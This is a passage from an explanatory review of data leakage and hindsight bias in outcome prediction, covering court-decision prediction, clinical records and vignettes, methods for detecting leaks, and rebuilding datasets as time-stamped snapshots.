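- The parties seldom dispute the facts in this section, only their legal significance.

These points make outright invention unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against selection. Both parties can agree that every sentence is true even when the choice of sentences reveals information about the outcome. Aletras and colleagues accept that their reasons don't rule out indirect bias.

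A team led by Medvedeva later reported that the original inputs also still contained some of the court's arguments, with references to the outcome, which made the results too optimistic. The original paper's counts suggest further problems with extraction. It says that 162 of the Article 3 cases had no section on the law because the court had found them inadmissible, and that inadmissible cases counted as non-violations. But only 125 of the 250 Article 3 cases were non-violations.

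### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) proposed separate names for three tasks that researchers had all called "prediction". A program *identifies* an outcome when it finds the verdict in a text that states it. It *categorises* judgments when it sorts decided cases by outcome, using other parts of the court's text. It *forecasts* an outcome when it uses only material from before the decision. Aletras and colleagues meant to categorise judgments, but the arguments left in their texts also let the models identify some outcomes.

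*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) compared categorising and forecasting on the same cases. Before examining some complaints, the European Court sends the government concerned a summary of the applicant's account of the facts, with questions to answer. The court publishes these "communicated cases", often years before it decides them. The team trained models either on these documents or on the facts in the final judgments, and always tested them on cases decided after the training cases.

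The scores below are macro F1 scores, which are F1 scores averaged over the outcomes. F1 is like the F2 score from the chest X-ray study but gives its two parts equal weight. H-BERT is a neural network built on a language model.

| Year of decision | SVM, facts in judgment | SVM, earlier document | H-BERT, facts in judgment | H-BERT, earlier document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
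| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In the first four years, both models did much better with the facts in the judgment than with those in the earlier documents. The judgments were slightly longer, at about 2,000 words against 1,800, so Medvedeva and colleagues also cut them to the length of the earlier documents. The SVM still scored 0.77 for 2018 and 0.83 for 2019. They concluded that the final ruling affects how the court formulates the facts.

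That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The earlier document gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment follows an investigation and also includes the state's side. A fuller account would improve predictions even if its author didn't know the outcome. Medvedeva and colleagues make this point themselves.

H-BERT's results suggest that a fuller account of the events is not the whole explanation. The team's version used only the first eight facts of each text, which generally concern the applicant and the procedure, not the alleged violation. A better description of the events therefore seems unlikely to explain its rise from 0.64 to 0.92 in 2019.

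The format of the documents might explain part of the gap. The non-violation class included cases that the court had rejected as inadmissible on the merits, and the court issues those decisions as a separate type of document. Standard phrases in the facts could then reveal the outcome even if nobody had slanted the choice of facts. The SVM's 100 most influential phrases averaged 2.5 words in the judgments and 1.4 in the earlier documents, as one would expect if it relied on set phrases.

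The results for 2020 are hard to reconcile with any explanation. The advantage of the judgments almost disappeared for the SVM and reversed for H-BERT. The team looked for a cause but found none, and the court had changed neither its policies nor the format of its judgments.

Medvedeva (2022), in *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions*, found that most existing systems could not forecast decisions, although their developers claimed they could. Medvedeva and McBride then reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) used suitable data, and only 7 of those used text. Three more used private data, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was suitable.

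Accuracy is much lower in the papers whose data is suitable for forecasting. Studies that used judgments reported accuracies as high as 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court. Only one text-based forecasting study exceeded 70%, reaching 75% with communicated cases. A later study with a similar but smaller dataset got 65% to 68%. These figures come from different courts and different mixes of outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison on the same cases.

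Even the summary of a communicated case isn't available to someone deciding whether to apply to the court, because the court writes it only after accepting an application. Medvedeva and McBride therefore want developers to identify the user first and then test the system on the information that user would have. They don't object to training on judgments, as long as the test uses only documents from before the decision.

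Documents written before a decision can also contain earlier decisions. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study in which models predicted whether a US bar association would investigate complaints of misconduct by lawyers. Models using the text of the complaint reached a weighted F1 score of at most 0.52. The score rose to 0.70 only when the models used allegation codes assigned by intake staff. Much of the predictive information therefore came from people who had already assessed the complaint.

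### Phrases that reveal who won

Researchers often can't get documents from before the decision. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for traces of the decision in judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models had to predict whether each of 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments had succeeded, failed or ended in some other way.

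The inputs were a few words describing the claim and a summary of the facts, usually about 80 words long. A language model had written the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome, but lawyers found language that revealed it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (26%). Most of the models did better on those claims than on the rest.

The team then asked another language model to judge 5,000 three-word phrases, and it marked 200 of them as revealing the outcome. They included "claimant failed to", which was a strong sign of a lost claim. The team tested what happened with and without these phrases:

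| Test | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases in training and testing | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 marked phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases in training, marked phrases removed for testing | 0.609 |
| Marked phrases removed before training | 0.616 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | About 0.51 |

A model that always answered "lost" would score about 0.22, so the 200 phrases alone carry a lot of information. But removing them before training barely reduced performance. Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit such shortcuts when available but can still find useful signals without them, and that judgments are usable if researchers audit them first.

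The conclusion depends on an unreliable list of phrases. A law professor and a PhD candidate who checked 30 of the phrases agreed on 73% of them, and the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. One of the marked phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", begins the name of a legal claim about wages. A worker's lawyer would know the claim before the hearing, so the phrase isn't a leak.

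The list can also miss leaks. With "claimant failed to" removed, a model might learn from a differently worded phrase with the same meaning. The model scored 0.616 without these 200 phrases, but the remaining text could still contain hindsight. Removing phrases also can't undo a judge's decision to leave a fact out.

### Admission notes taken from discharge summaries

Doctors write an admission note soon after a patient arrives, so it is a natural input for predicting the rest of the stay. Few such notes are public, so *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) proposes simulating newly arrived patients by extracting the relevant parts of discharge summaries in the MIMIC-III database. Earlier work used progress notes from later in the stay, which already contain decisions made at admission and may come too late to warn doctors about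 a risk.

After extraction removes the sections about surgery and death, the remaining text still reflects what the author knew while writing it. Even true statements can leak a diagnosis. In a made-up example, a hospital has 100 patients with an infected heart valve and 100 with some other infection. In each group, 30 patients had dental treatment in the past month, so dental treatment doesn't help predict which infection a patient in this hospital has.

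A doctor who knows that a patient had an infected valve will probably remember the dental treatment, because it is a textbook cause. Suppose the discharge summaries mention it for 27 of the 30 patients with an infected valve and for 3 of the 30 others. A model trained on these summaries learns that a mention of dental treatment means a 90% chance (27 in 30) of an infected valve. If doctors then ask 60 new patients about dental treatment and write down every answer, all 60 notes will mention it. The model will give all 60 patients a 90% risk, but only 30 of them have an infected valve.

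It is uncertain how often this happens in real discharge summaries. A busy doctor may copy the history word for word from the admission note, which would then contain no hindsight. A hospital with both documents could measure the effect by training a model on the extracted notes and testing it on the original admission notes of other patients.

### Vignettes written from the diagnosis

Medical examinations often use vignettes, short descriptions of a patient followed by a question such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?" Developers also use these questions to test language models. The writer of a vignette usually starts with the diagnosis and chooses details that lead to it, much as crowdworkers write text to fit a given label.

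A vignette might describe a student with a sore throat, swollen glands and a rash that appeared after she took amoxicillin. Medical students learn that this combination suggests glandular fever, which is why the writer included the rash. In a real record, the rash might be missing because nobody asked about it, or it might appear among twenty other complaints. The writer has already decided which details matter, which is a large part of making a diagnosis.

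Vignettes can still show whether a student or a model knows what a set of findings suggests. But the score doesn't measure how well a model would diagnose patients from their records, where nobody has yet selected the findings.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), twelve open clinical language models lost about ten percentage points of accuracy when the same cases were retold in a patient's voice. Larger models were no better at avoiding the loss, and changing the prompt barely helped. The loss persisted even when the models also received the full clinical vignette.

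That result reflects wording more than the choice of facts, because the retold cases described the same illnesses. Some of the loss could come from the rewriting process rather than the patient's voice, since the study did not generate a neutral paraphrase under the same settings. The study tested models of up to 24 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ for the largest commercial models or in real conversations.

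### Separating hindsight from better information

Experiments show that models can use visible traces such as drains, ink and phrases like "claimant failed to". It is plausible that an author's choice of which true facts to include also leaks the outcome, though this is a further inference. The European Court results are consistent with it, but fuller information or differences in format could also explain them.

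An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two writers the same information. In medicine, two doctors would each summarise an *as-of snapshot*, the record exactly as staff could see it at a chosen moment before the diagnosis. One doctor would not know the diagnosis. The other would know it but could include only facts from the snapshot. Both summaries would have the same length and format. Each doctor would write both kinds of summary, for different patients, so that differences in the doctors' styles would cancel out.

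If models predict the diagnosis better from the summaries written with hindsight, the writer's knowledge of the diagnosis must be the cause, because the available facts are the same. Testing the models on the raw snapshot as well would show how much they gain from having any doctor organise the record. That gain is legitimate if a doctor will also organise the record in practice.

The same design would work for a court if two clerks each summarised the complete file, including both parties' submissions and evidence, and only one of them knew the judgment. If models scored equally well on the two sets of summaries, the original defence by Aletras and colleagues would look much stronger, and something other than the choice of facts would have to explain the gap between judgments and communicated cases.

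## How leaks are detected

Held-out data from the same archive can't expose a leak, because the test cases have the same defect as the training cases. Practitioners need other checks, and it makes sense to start with those that require only a description of the data. Slow checks, such as running the model live for a year, can wait until it has passed the others.

### Tracing where each input comes from

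Before training anything, the team writes down who creates each input, why, and when. The last question has several answers. Yang and colleagues distinguish the time when staff collect a measurement, the time when the result exists, and the time when clinicians can see it. Suppose the hospital in the hip replacement example runs its model at 08:00 on Tuesday:

| Input | Who creates it, and why | Collected | Completed | Visible | Fair at 08:00? |
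|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A nurse, on a routine round | 05:00 | 05:00 | 05:10 | Yes |
| Blood culture order | A doctor who suspects an infection | 07:20 | 07:20 | 07:20 | Only if the model is for suspected cases |
| White cell count | The laboratory, at the doctor's request | 07:40 | 08:10 | 08:10 | No |
| "Abnormal" flag on the count | The laboratory's software | 07:40 | Wednesday | Wednesday | No |
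| Discharge code | A coder, for billing | After discharge | The following week | The following week | No |

If a database dates laboratory values by when the nurse drew the blood, a model making a prediction at 08:00 could use a white cell count that nobody could see until 08:10. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) report in *Mind the Performance Gap* that at the University of Michigan's hospital, flags on laboratory results could appear up to a day after the results themselves. The start and end dates of medications also changed after entry, as did the names of some laboratory tests.

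The reason for each entry matters as much as its time. Timestamps don't distinguish a routine lactate test from one that a worried doctor ordered, so someone who knows the ward has to help fill in the table. The label should have its own row showing whether a coder assigned it or a rule computed it from the inputs.

Software can detect some leaks. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a provenance check for auditing AI agents that develop clinical prediction models. The check gives each input a 1 if it exists by the prediction time and a 0 otherwise. A feature computed from several columns gets the lowest value among them, so a "risk score" that includes the length of stay fails. A feature with no stated source also fails.

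Bao and colleagues tested the provenance check on synthetic hospital records with three leaking columns. In each of ten runs, an automatic procedure repeatedly added the feature that most improved the AUROC, and it chose all three leaking columns. A filter with a list of forbidden column names caught the leak every time. After the researchers renamed the columns, for example calling length of stay "severity index", the filter missed the leak in all ten runs, while the provenance check still caught it in all ten.

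The check does not verify the stated sources, so it misses false entries. Bao and colleagues knew when every value in the synthetic records became available because they had generated the data. For their real hospital data, they judged this from the meaning of each field, and no independent clinicians have reviewed those judgments.

### Scores that look too good

Near-perfect accuracy on a problem that doctors find hard is a reason to look for a leak, and so is a single feature that predicts the outcome almost perfectly. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a software package that scores each feature's association with the target and flags any score of 0.90 or more. In one demonstration, a model with random numbers as predictors had an AUROC of 0.54. Adding each person's average outcome, a feature computed from the labels, raised the AUROC to 0.92.

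The package also tests whether the predictions are associated with the target by shuffling the labels many times and checking whether the model does better with the real ones. Both a leaking model and a good model with no leak will pass, so Korkmaz doesn't treat the result as proof that a leak is present or absent.

A fixed threshold misses leaks that are strong but not decisive. The test order in the earlier worked example had an AUROC of 0.875 on its own, so a threshold of 0.90 would not flag it.

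Screening for implausibly high accuracy can miss a leak when earlier published results share it, because those results shape what seems plausible. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) examined models that use a US national health survey to identify people who have had a heart attack. Dozens of studies had reported AUROCs near 0.89, so a new model with a similar score would not have seemed suspicious. The usual inputs included a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which may follow from the heart attack. When the team removed these two inputs, the AUROC of all ten of its models fell to about 0.84.

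Clean and leaking models can also have the same accuracy. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) compares models with and without leaking inputs. Without leakage, accuracy ranged from 92.5% for AdaBoost to 97.5% for LightGBM. Inputs that were only correlated with the diagnostic criteria raised AdaBoost to 97.5%, the same as LightGBM without leakage. Inputs that define the disease raised every model to between 98.75% and 100%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 80, so the difference between 97.5% and 98.75% may be a single patient.

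A team that looks only at the AUROC could also easily overlook a leak. On 430,731 admissions in MIMIC-IV, Bao and colleagues found that late laboratory values, procedures and length of stay raised the AUROC for death in hospital by only 0.07, but raised the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) by 0.38. The AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged patients who are true cases, averaged as the alert threshold moves from catching a few cases to catching all of them. Only 2% of these patients died, and when an outcome is that rare, a small improvement in ranking can remove many of the false alarms among the patients ranked at highest risk.

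### Training on the traces alone

If a model does well without any measurements of the patient, its inputs must contain the answer in some other form. This gives a set of simple comparisons:

1. Train a model on decision traces alone, such as orders without their results.
2. Train one on missingness alone, replacing each value with 1 if it exists and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train one on metadata alone, such as identifiers, record length and hospital site.
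4. Compare each of these with the full model, and with a model that has every input except those.

The charges-only models of Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues illustrate the first comparison. The third comparison would have revealed the leak through patient identifiers in the 2008 breast cancer contest.

A high score for the traces alone doesn't show how much they add to the other inputs. *Conditional mutual information* measures that. For target *Y*, decision traces *D* and other inputs *X*,

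I(*Y*; *D* | *X*) = H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *D*).

H is the average uncertainty about the target given the inputs after the bar. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. In the worked example with 100 sick patients among 1,000, let *X* be the physical sign and *D* the test order. Knowing the sign leaves 0.42 bits of uncertainty per patient, and knowing both leaves 0.23. The order therefore removes 0.19 bits, or 45% of the uncertainty that remained after the sign was known.

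Yang and colleagues prove that this quantity equals how much the traces reduce the best possible model's log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A team can therefore estimate it by training two good models, one with the traces and one without, and taking the difference between their log losses on held-out patients. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of both models.

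A high value proves that, in these data, the traces contain information about the target that the other inputs lack. It doesn't prove that a particular model uses that information, unless the gap between the model's log loss and the best possible log loss is smaller than the gain. It also doesn't prove that the information came from a doctor's judgement. Yang and colleagues construct two situations with identical data, so no calculation from the patients' inputs and outcomes can distinguish them. In one, doctors recognise the condition and order a test. In the other, a routine process triggered by the patient's state orders the test, whatever the doctors think.

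A low value doesn't rule out leakage either. If staff measure blood pressure more often when they are worried about a patient, and *X* already includes the number of readings, the orders may add little even though the model still depends on the staff's worry.

Removing inputs in stages shows how much of a score depends on each group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this with 442,067 survey respondents, and the ranges below cover all ten models:

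| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.89 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Without the heart disease diagnosis and chest CT | 0.84 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Also without a previous stroke | 0.83–0.84 | 0.23–0.24 |
| Only 15 facts that people can report without a clinician | 0.82 | 0.21–0.22 |

Within each row, the choice of model made almost no difference. Some of the first drop, which the study's title calls target leakage, may reflect legitimate prediction. Angina can precede a heart attack by years, and the target is whether someone has *ever* had a heart attack, so the data don't show which came first. The drop of 0.05 includes everything the two inputs contribute, including any genuine warning they give. The target also covers only heart attacks that respondents already know about, so even the models with fewer inputs haven't been shown to find undiagnosed disease.

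Such comparisons are fair only if both models have the same training patients and the same test patients. If the splits differ, Korkmaz's package reports the difference in scores but omits the significance test, because the splits could have caused the difference.

### Asking which inputs the model relies on

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. A common method, SHAP, averages how much the prediction changes when an input is added to different combinations of the others. The team building the model then checks whether the inputs with the largest shares would be available at prediction time and appropriate to use.

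*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a language model that read the notes of 1,956 spine surgery patients. The model predicted which patients would go home the day after the operation, and 438 of them did. The team had filtered the notes by time, but words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were still among the strongest influences on the predictions, because surgeons had written down their plans before the patients left.

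The team then hid such words in the training notes and retrained the model. The new model made more cautious and better-calibrated predictions, but its AUROC did not consistently improve. In the study's example, the team hid only "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The remaining words still suggest an early discharge, and Cho and colleagues accept that a language model may infer what is missing. They also accept that some hidden words recorded legitimate planning, which would be useful to a manager who allocates beds.

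The study's procedure hid a word only if it had a high SHAP value and was on a list of discharge terms drawn up beforehand, so it could not remove a leak that nobody had thought of. The notes may contain such a leak. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, the study describes removing only notes from the day before discharge onwards. If later notes from those patients remained, a phrase like "second day after surgery" would reveal a longer stay. Elsewhere, the study describes all the notes as coming from the day of surgery, so its description of the filtering for longer stays may just be loosely worded.

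An *ablation* removes an input and retrains the model to see how far the score falls. It can badly understate a leak when inputs overlap. Suppose the doctors in the worked example always order a lactate test with the blood culture. Deleting only the culture order leaves the AUROC at 0.92, because the lactate order contains the same information. Deleting both lowers it to 0.70. SHAP may split the credit between the two orders, so each looks less important than the doctors' suspicion that prompted them.

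An ablation can also overstate the role of judgement when the input reflects the patient's condition too, as a ventilator order does. For these reasons, Yang and colleagues hold that neither feature importance nor a single ablation can establish how much clinical judgement contributed. Recorded reasons for each order and timestamped notes of clinical suspicion would be better evidence. Hagmann and colleagues' procedure is a more suitable test when the suspected fault is a label computed from the inputs.

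### Testing before anyone suspected the disease

An early-warning model has to work before clinicians act, so the most direct test is to evaluate it there:

1. Choose a recognition proxy before looking at the results, with rules for routine orders, missing times and patients who have no proxy.
2. Discard every prediction made after the proxy.
3. Measure the AUROC and calibration on the remaining predictions.
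4. Repeat the test with other plausible proxies.

Every proxy has drawbacks. A note that mentions a suspected infection is closest to the doctor's thinking, but doctors write notes late and inconsistently. A blood culture order has a clear time, but it may come from a routine protocol. The first antibiotic is well defined but usually comes after the doctor has made a decision. The first Epic Sepsis Model did no better than chance on this kind of test, while the second kept nearly all of its performance.

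It is tempting to treat the fall in AUROC as the size of the leak. But cutting off the predictions also changes which patients remain and how many of them are sick. In a made-up example, a model's only input is whether a patient has a raised temperature, so it has no decision traces at all. Before the model first runs, doctors have already ordered tests for most of the obvious cases:

| | Sick, raised temperature | Sick, normal temperature | Healthy, raised temperature | Healthy, normal temperature | AUROC |
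|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60 | 40 | 180 | 720 | 0.70 |
| Already tested | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 | – |
| Left after the cut-off | 10 | 30 | 120 | 700 | 0.55 |

The AUROC falls by 0.15 even without a leak, because the sick patients who remain are mostly those whose temperature is normal. The share of patients who are sick also falls, from 10% to 4.7%. An AUROC of 0.55 is still the right figure for judging the model as an early warning. To see how much the traces matter, the team should compare models with and without them on the same remaining patients.

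Some developers may claim more than this, namely that their model recognises a change in a patient's condition before the staff do. Yang and colleagues propose three tests for that claim:

1. **Is there a valid reference?** Reviewers judge, at a series of times, whether the record shows a meaningful change in the patient's condition. They see only what was visible at each time, without the model's output or the later outcome. They also review patients who had no later complication. To prevent hindsight, they see each record in order and can't revise earlier answers, or different reviewers judge different times. A validated rule can replace the reviewers.
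2. **Does the model agree with the reference?** The team measures the model's AUROC and calibration against these judgements and counts false alerts per day of patient care.
3. **Does the alert come first?** The team compares the time of the first alert with the reviewers' judgements and with the recognition proxy.

Suppose reviewers of the hip replacement patient's record find no change at 04:00 but see one at 06:00. The change became recognisable somewhere in between, and the doctor ordered the blood culture at 07:20. The meaning of the model's first alert depends on its time:

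| First alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 03:30 | It predicted a change that was not yet recognisable |
| 05:30 | The order of events is uncertain |
| 06:30 | It recognised the change 50 minutes before the order |
| 07:30 | It came after the doctor had acted |

Yang and colleagues propose these tests but present no data from trying them. Expert review of many records at many times would be expensive. The reviewers might see temperature readings that exist only because a nurse was worried, so their reference is not entirely free of clinical judgement. A successful result would show only that the model was ahead of the proxy, not that it was ahead of the doctor's first suspicion.

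### Editing a record

A team can also test a finished model by changing one detail in a record and rerunning the model without retraining. The team deletes a suspicious order or sentence and then, as a control, a harmless one of similar length. It should also delete anything that depends on the removed item, because a record with a blood culture result but no order for it would be impossible, and the model's response to it would mean little.

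In the worked example, a patient with the physical sign and a test order has a predicted risk of 84%. If the team deletes the order, the prediction drops to 6.6%, which shows that the model depends heavily on it. But a good early-warning model would predict 25%, the true risk before anyone has ordered a test.

Editing a trace in a patient's record shows how much the model depends on that trace for that patient, but not whether the dependence is legitimate. Edits also can't easily test for hindsight spread through a whole text, as in a court's choice of facts, because there is no single sentence to delete. If the label is wrong, the model can respond sensibly to every edit and still predict the wrong thing.

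### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but staff don't see its scores, so the scores can't influence care. Fields that nobody has filled in yet are empty, as they would be in real use. Months later, the team extracts the same patients' data from the archive and compares the model's results on the two versions.

Ötles and colleagues did this with a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. They had trained a logistic regression on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, with 8,070 yes-or-no features. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored patients daily in 26,864 stays, of which 188 involved the infection. The team compared three sets of data:

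| Data | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, from the archive | 0.778 (0.744–0.815) | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, from the archive | 0.783 (0.755–0.815) | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 (0.737–0.801) | 0.189 |

The middle row makes it possible to separate two causes of the change. The first and second rows use the same data pipeline in different years, so the difference between them comes from changes in patients and care. The second and third rows use the same patients but different pipelines:

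0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The passage of time slightly improved the AUROC, and the pipeline change reduced it by 0.016. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty. The confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and the reduction from the pipeline change was not statistically significant. Even a year of data included too few infections to measure a difference this small.

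By contrast, nearly all of the deterioration in the Brier score (0.023 of 0.026) came with the change of year. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, but a model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.007. They used each patient's highest risk score during the stay, and those scores were far too high to serve as probabilities.

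The comparison also showed that 77% of the 8,070 features had at least one discrepancy between the live and archived data, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient days. The team then replaced the live values with archived ones, one group of features at a time, using data from the first half of the trial. Archived values for past medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest gain from any group. For current medications, the team switched from doctors' orders to the doses given, because doctors often cancel or change orders.

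Not all of this gap is leakage. Some archived values were unavailable or different when the model ran, but the live system also missed information that was available at the time. It failed to run on 10 days, and the two pipelines processed patient location codes differently. The live and archived risk scores differed by more than 0.5 in 46 stays, 41 of which included many days when the live system had failed.

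A silent trial will also miss leakage from a clinician's judgement if the record of that judgement is already available when the model makes its prediction. The blood culture order, for example, is in the live data at 07:30, just as it is in the archive. To test for this leakage, the team has to combine the silent trial with a cut-off at a recognition proxy.

### Why a second hospital may not reveal a leak

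Many researchers test a model on another hospital's data, which is known as external validation. This is a good test of whether the model works for different patients, but it won't reveal the leak if the second hospital creates its records in the same way. The antibiotic-only model from the earlier example would score 0.90 on any archive with the same pattern of treatment, but 0.5 when used at 06:00 in those hospitals.

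Testing on a later year can also miss a leak. After removing the two suspect inputs, Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models, unchanged, to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, and the AUROC moved by no more than 0.002. The AUROC of the original models, with those inputs, would probably have been just as stable, since heart attack survivors would be as likely to report a heart disease diagnosis in 2023 as in 2022.

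A poor result at a second hospital doesn't prove that a model had a leak. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* lists other causes, such as different definitions of the target or a different mix of diseases. It gives the example of CheXNet, a model for reading chest X-rays. Its developers first put images from the same patients in both the training and test data. After they corrected this, the model's performance still didn't carry over to other sites.

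The table sets external validation beside the other methods, for each of the three ways in which decision traces reach a model:

| Method | Record made too late | Record in time, but containing a judgement | Label produced by the decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance table | Finds it if the times are correct | Finds candidates from the reason for each entry | Finds it if the label has its own row |
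| Accuracy and single-feature screens | Find strong leaks | Usually miss it | Can flag a label computed from one input |
| Reduced-input baselines | Show how much late fields add | Show how much traces add, but not why | Give a hint if traces alone predict the label |
| Attribution and ablation | Point to suspicious inputs | Show reliance, but not its origin | Can point to an input that defines the label |
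| Cut-off at a recognition proxy | Misses late values copied into early predictions | Tests for it directly | Misses it unless reviewers supply a new reference |
| Edits to a record | Show reliance on a known field | Show reliance on a known trace | Miss it |
| Silent running | Finds it, because the field is still empty | Misses it without a proxy cut-off | Misses it |
| External validation | Misses it if both archives include the late field | Misses it if doctors at both hospitals act alike | Misses it if both hospitals assign labels alike |

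## Removing leaks and rebuilding the dataset

Deleting the entries that contain a leak can itself reveal the answer. This happened in the INFORMS 2008 data-mining contest, when the organisers tried to remove a leak this way.

Contestants had to find the records of patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The data came in four tables, covering hospital stays, diagnosed conditions, drugs and demographics. Three had a field for diagnostic codes, so the pneumonia code could be in any of those three. The organisers removed the code wherever it appeared and left the rest of each record unchanged.

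Each record in the hospital table had space for up to four codes. Another field, SPECCOND, showed whether the record concerned a medical condition or something else, such as an accounting entry. These invented records show the effect of the deletion:

| Record | Codes before | Codes after | Medical record? | Pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | None | Yes | Yes |
| B | Pneumonia, heart failure | Heart failure | Yes | Yes |
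| C | Heart failure | Heart failure | Yes | No |
| D | None | None | No | No |

Record A now lists no medical condition. Rosset and colleagues, who won the contest, found that every such record in the test data was a positive case. Record B looks the same as record C, so a missing condition identified only some of the positives.

The winners estimated that the leak alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly above the runner-up's 0.83. The winning entry, which included the leak as a feature, scored 0.88. The winners also reached 0.88 without that feature by using ACORA, a program that builds features automatically by summarising linked tables. They concluded that the features it built had probably captured the leak too.

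A much simpler model could do the same. A logistic regression with the number of codes as a numerical input had an AUROC of 0.80, which rose to 0.88 when the team treated the number as a category. Using categories gives "no codes" its own weight, whereas a numerical input forces the predicted risk to rise or fall steadily as the number of codes increases. In an ordinary project, a team might have welcomed this improvement without knowing its source.

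More careful deletion would not have fixed the problem. Rosset and colleagues point out that the records still contained information that staff had updated after the pneumonia began, and that the database lacked the precise times needed to separate it out. They suggest instead giving a model everything known about a patient up to a chosen date and having it predict whether pneumonia appears within a fixed period afterwards. This requires knowing when each record was created and when each condition was diagnosed.

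### Building the record forwards

Their suggestion reverses the order of work. The researchers don't start with the finished record and remove what looks suspicious. They start with nothing and add only what existed at the prediction time, which produces an as-of snapshot:

1. Choose the prediction time by a rule that applies to every patient, such as 06:00 each day.
2. Choose the patients using only information available at that time.
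3. In each source table, discard every row that the system stored later.
4. Join the remaining rows and calculate the features.
5. Take the target from a stated period after the prediction time.

The second step is easy to get wrong. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that makes predictions for heart patients throughout their hospital stay. If the researchers select these patients by their discharge codes, nobody can apply the same rule on the day of admission. They could instead use the reason for admission or codes from earlier stays, or start the predictions when a patient moves to the cardiology ward.

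The third step has to come before the fourth. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings* (2026) describes a procedure for predicting students' results from their activity in online courses. For a prediction time *t*, it first cuts every source *S* down to

S^(≤t) = {r ∈ S : τ(r) ≤ t},

where τ(*r*) is the timestamp of row *r*. Suppose a student scores 40 and 50 on two early quizzes, then 90 and 100 on two later ones. Her average at the time of the early warning is 45, but her average for the whole course is 70. Once a program has calculated the 70, filtering by date can't take the later scores out of it.

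The procedure also records the latest timestamp used for each student and group of features, and stops the run if any is later than *t*. This catches mistakes in the code, but the check depends on τ(*r*) being the time when the entry reached the system. If τ(*r*) is the time of the event instead, an entry added after *t* can pass.

Albu and colleagues recommend a further test of the code. A team processes the full record of a finished hospital stay at once, then processes it again step by step, adding data only up to each prediction time. Both runs should produce the same model inputs at each prediction time. Because both runs use the archive's timestamps, this test also can't detect leaks caused by wrong timestamps.

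Kaufman and colleagues combine careful data management with what they call a *learn-predict separation*, which requires two things of the training data. Each case's inputs must be legitimate for predicting that case's target, and no training case may reveal the answer to a case the team will use to test the model.

Snapshots meet the first condition but may not meet the second. Suppose a man develops sepsis during a January stay in the test set, then returns in March for a stay in the training set. His March admission history correctly mentions the sepsis. A model that can recognise him from his other details could use that history to answer the January case. Training only on stays that ended before the test period began avoids the problem.

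### One blood count with four timestamps

A single laboratory value can have several times attached to it. Albu and colleagues list the order, the planned and actual collection of the sample, the preliminary result and the validated result. Suppose the white cell count of the man with the hip replacement has this history, with values in thousands of cells per microlitre:

| Time | Event | Value |
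|---|---|---|
| 07:20 | The doctor orders the count | – |
| 07:40 | A nurse draws the blood | – |
| 08:10 | The laboratory releases a preliminary result | 15.1 |
| 09:30 | A specialist validates a corrected result | 14.6 |

Many archives would keep only the final value, with the collection time. A program that filters by that time gives the model 14.6 at any prediction time from 07:40 onwards:

| Prediction time | Count in the as-of snapshot | Count when filtering by collection time |
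|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | None | None |
| 08:00 | None | 14.6 |
| 09:00 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| 10:00 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

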